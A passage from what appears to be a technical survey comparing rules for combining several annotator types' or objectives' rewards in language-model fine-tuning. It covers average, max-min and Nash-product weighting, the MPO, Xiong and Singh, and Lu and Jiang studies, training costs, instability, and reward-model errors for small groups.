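The adjusted method should win because it optimizes this target directly, so the size of the gap matters more. The gap is large in three of the five rows for harmlessness and helpfulness, but negligible in three of the five for harmlessness and humor. The effect of changing the rule can therefore depend heavily on which rewards are paired.

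Xiong and Singh also tried training directly on the nonlinear combination of rewards, which usually did worst. The formula needs nonnegative rewards, so they replaced negative ones with zero. They suspect that this left training with no signal wherever a reward was negative. If so, the poor results came from the reward models' arbitrary zero point and are weak evidence about the rule.

### Comparisons that change more than the rule

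Xiong and Singh next compared their method with max-min training. They describe their method as better, but each method had the higher minimum reward on one pair of objectives. Theirs was higher for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.03 against −0.14), and max-min training's was higher for harmlessness and humor (1.15 against 1.10). The training methods also differed, and the minimum of two raw rewards depends on where each reward's zero is set.

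Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, mix trained policies too. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for reward $k$ alone, the best policy for a weighted sum with weights that sum to one is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The method then only has to search for the max-min weights. Before the search, it subtracts from each reward the best score that reward could reach on its own, including the KL penalty. This makes the rule a form of minimax regret, so its objective differs from that of max-min on raw rewards.

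They trained Qwen2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare its answers with the original model's. The table gives the win rates in percent for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, in that order, with the lowest of the three in parentheses.

| Method | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of the models | 44.8, 59.4, 56.4 (44.8) | 51.9, 53.7, 50.0 (50.0) |
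| Max-min training | 44.6, 56.1, 51.4 (44.6) | 46.1, 53.8, 54.8 (46.1) |
| MPO | 46.3, 53.1, 54.1 (46.3) | 54.9, 53.1, 57.1 (53.1) |

The equal-weight average did at least as well as max-min training on the lowest win rate, which max-min should maximize. But max-min training used reinforcement learning with three ready-made reward models, scaled to unit variance, while the other two methods combined policies trained with DPO. Any of these differences could explain the result.

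The weights that MPO learned differed more from one another at $\beta=0.1$ than at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.1$, humor got almost no weight because the harmless policy was already humorous enough. An objective with no weight can still score well if optimizing another objective also raises its reward. But leaving out an objective completely at $\beta=0.5$ lowered its reward below the original model's in all three cases. Whether to include an annotator type at all may therefore matter more than its exact weight.

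Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine established methods and one of their own for *interference*, in which one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. On math problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, interference depended more on the model than on the method. It occurred with eight of the ten methods on one Qwen2.5 model, all ten on another, and only the equal-weight sum on a Qwen3 model.

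Their results on following instructions show how far a method can land from its goal. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The Tchebycheff method is meant to reduce the largest shortfall from an ideal score, much like minimax regret. Here it collapsed to one-token answers, and its worst score was 0, compared with 0.69 for the simple sum. This is a failure of optimization, because the sum's policy is better even under the worst-case rule. Nash-MTL was unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.31 in its helpfulness score across three runs, compared with 0.03 for the sum. It applies Nash bargaining to each training update, so it doesn't maximize the product of type values.

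Lu and Jiang also explain how a combined score can hurt one of its parts. They prove that a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the value of reward $r_k$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}(r_k,s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the combined score. In the running example, starting from an even lottery, both types gain from the first step only if the majority's weight is between 0.622 and 0.623. With any other weight, one type loses at first, whichever rule chose the weight.

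The next table adds the MaxMin-RLHF experiments and the warehouse simulation described earlier.

| Comparison | What changed besides the rule | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus statements | Nothing, but no retraining | The participants |
| Srewa and colleagues | Nothing | Predictors fitted to survey answers |
| Xiong and Singh, fixed weights | Nothing | Reward models |
| Xiong and Singh, max-min | Training method | Reward models |
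| Wang and colleagues | Normalization, reward source, training method | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Lu and Jiang | Optimization method | Mostly fixed scoring rules |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Number of reward models | GPT-4 for language models |
| Warehouse inspection | Normalization | Simulated agents' rewards |

Three of these seven studies used simulated annotators or agents, counting the survey predictors as simulated annotators, and three combined objectives instead of annotator types. Only the consensus experiment asked people to rate the outputs. No study trained policies under different rules on the same real annotators' rewards and then asked those annotators which policy they preferred.

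### Computing costs and instability

The average needs the fewest resources to train, because its fixed weights let the developer keep a single combined reward model in memory. Max-min and the Nash product need every type's reward model throughout training. Mixing trained policies avoids this, but the developer has to train one policy per type and keep them all to generate answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra memory and note that adding an objective means searching for the weights again.

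Max-min can also be unstable when the worst-off type alternates. Suppose each step in the running example multiplies each response's odds by $e^{r_k}$, where $k$ is the type that is currently worst off. Starting from an even lottery, the minority's value goes from 2.33 to 0.69, 3.82, 1.62 and 4.57 in the first four steps. Smaller steps reduce these swings but take longer. Xiong and Singh average the directions over rounds for stability, and Wang and colleagues likewise average the weights from all their updates.

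### Errors in a small type's reward model

If 3% of annotators belong to one type, 97% belong to another, and everyone answers equally often, the errors in the small type's estimated reward will be almost six times as large as those in the large type's. A population-weighted average largely offsets these errors by giving the small type little weight, but max-min and the Nash product can amplify them.

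Suppose the small type's reward model overrates one response by 1. Under the average, this error raises the response's combined score by 0.03 and, with $\beta=0.1$, multiplies its odds by 1.35. If max-min gives the type half the weight, the same error raises the score by 0.5 and multiplies the odds by about 150. The Nash product is usually less extreme than max-min. With population shares as exponents, it gives a 3% type about 24% of the total weight when that type's gain is a tenth of the majority's.

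Zhong and colleagues give the same error bounds for all three rules, but these bounds assume equally many comparisons from each type. A developer who plans to use max-min or the Nash product should therefore collect extra comparisons from types with few annotators, even though this makes the sample less representative.

### Trying a rule before training on it

Xiong and Singh point out that training on a combined reward has to start again whenever the rule changes. A developer with one policy per type, all trained at the same $\beta$, can avoid this, because the best policy for any weights is

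$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\sum_k\lambda_k}\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The developer can then find each rule's weights, generate answers with the corresponding mixtures, and see which prompts get different answers before training a policy with any of the rules. Language models write one token at a time, and mixing the policies at each token only approximates this formula, so the results are a rough guide.
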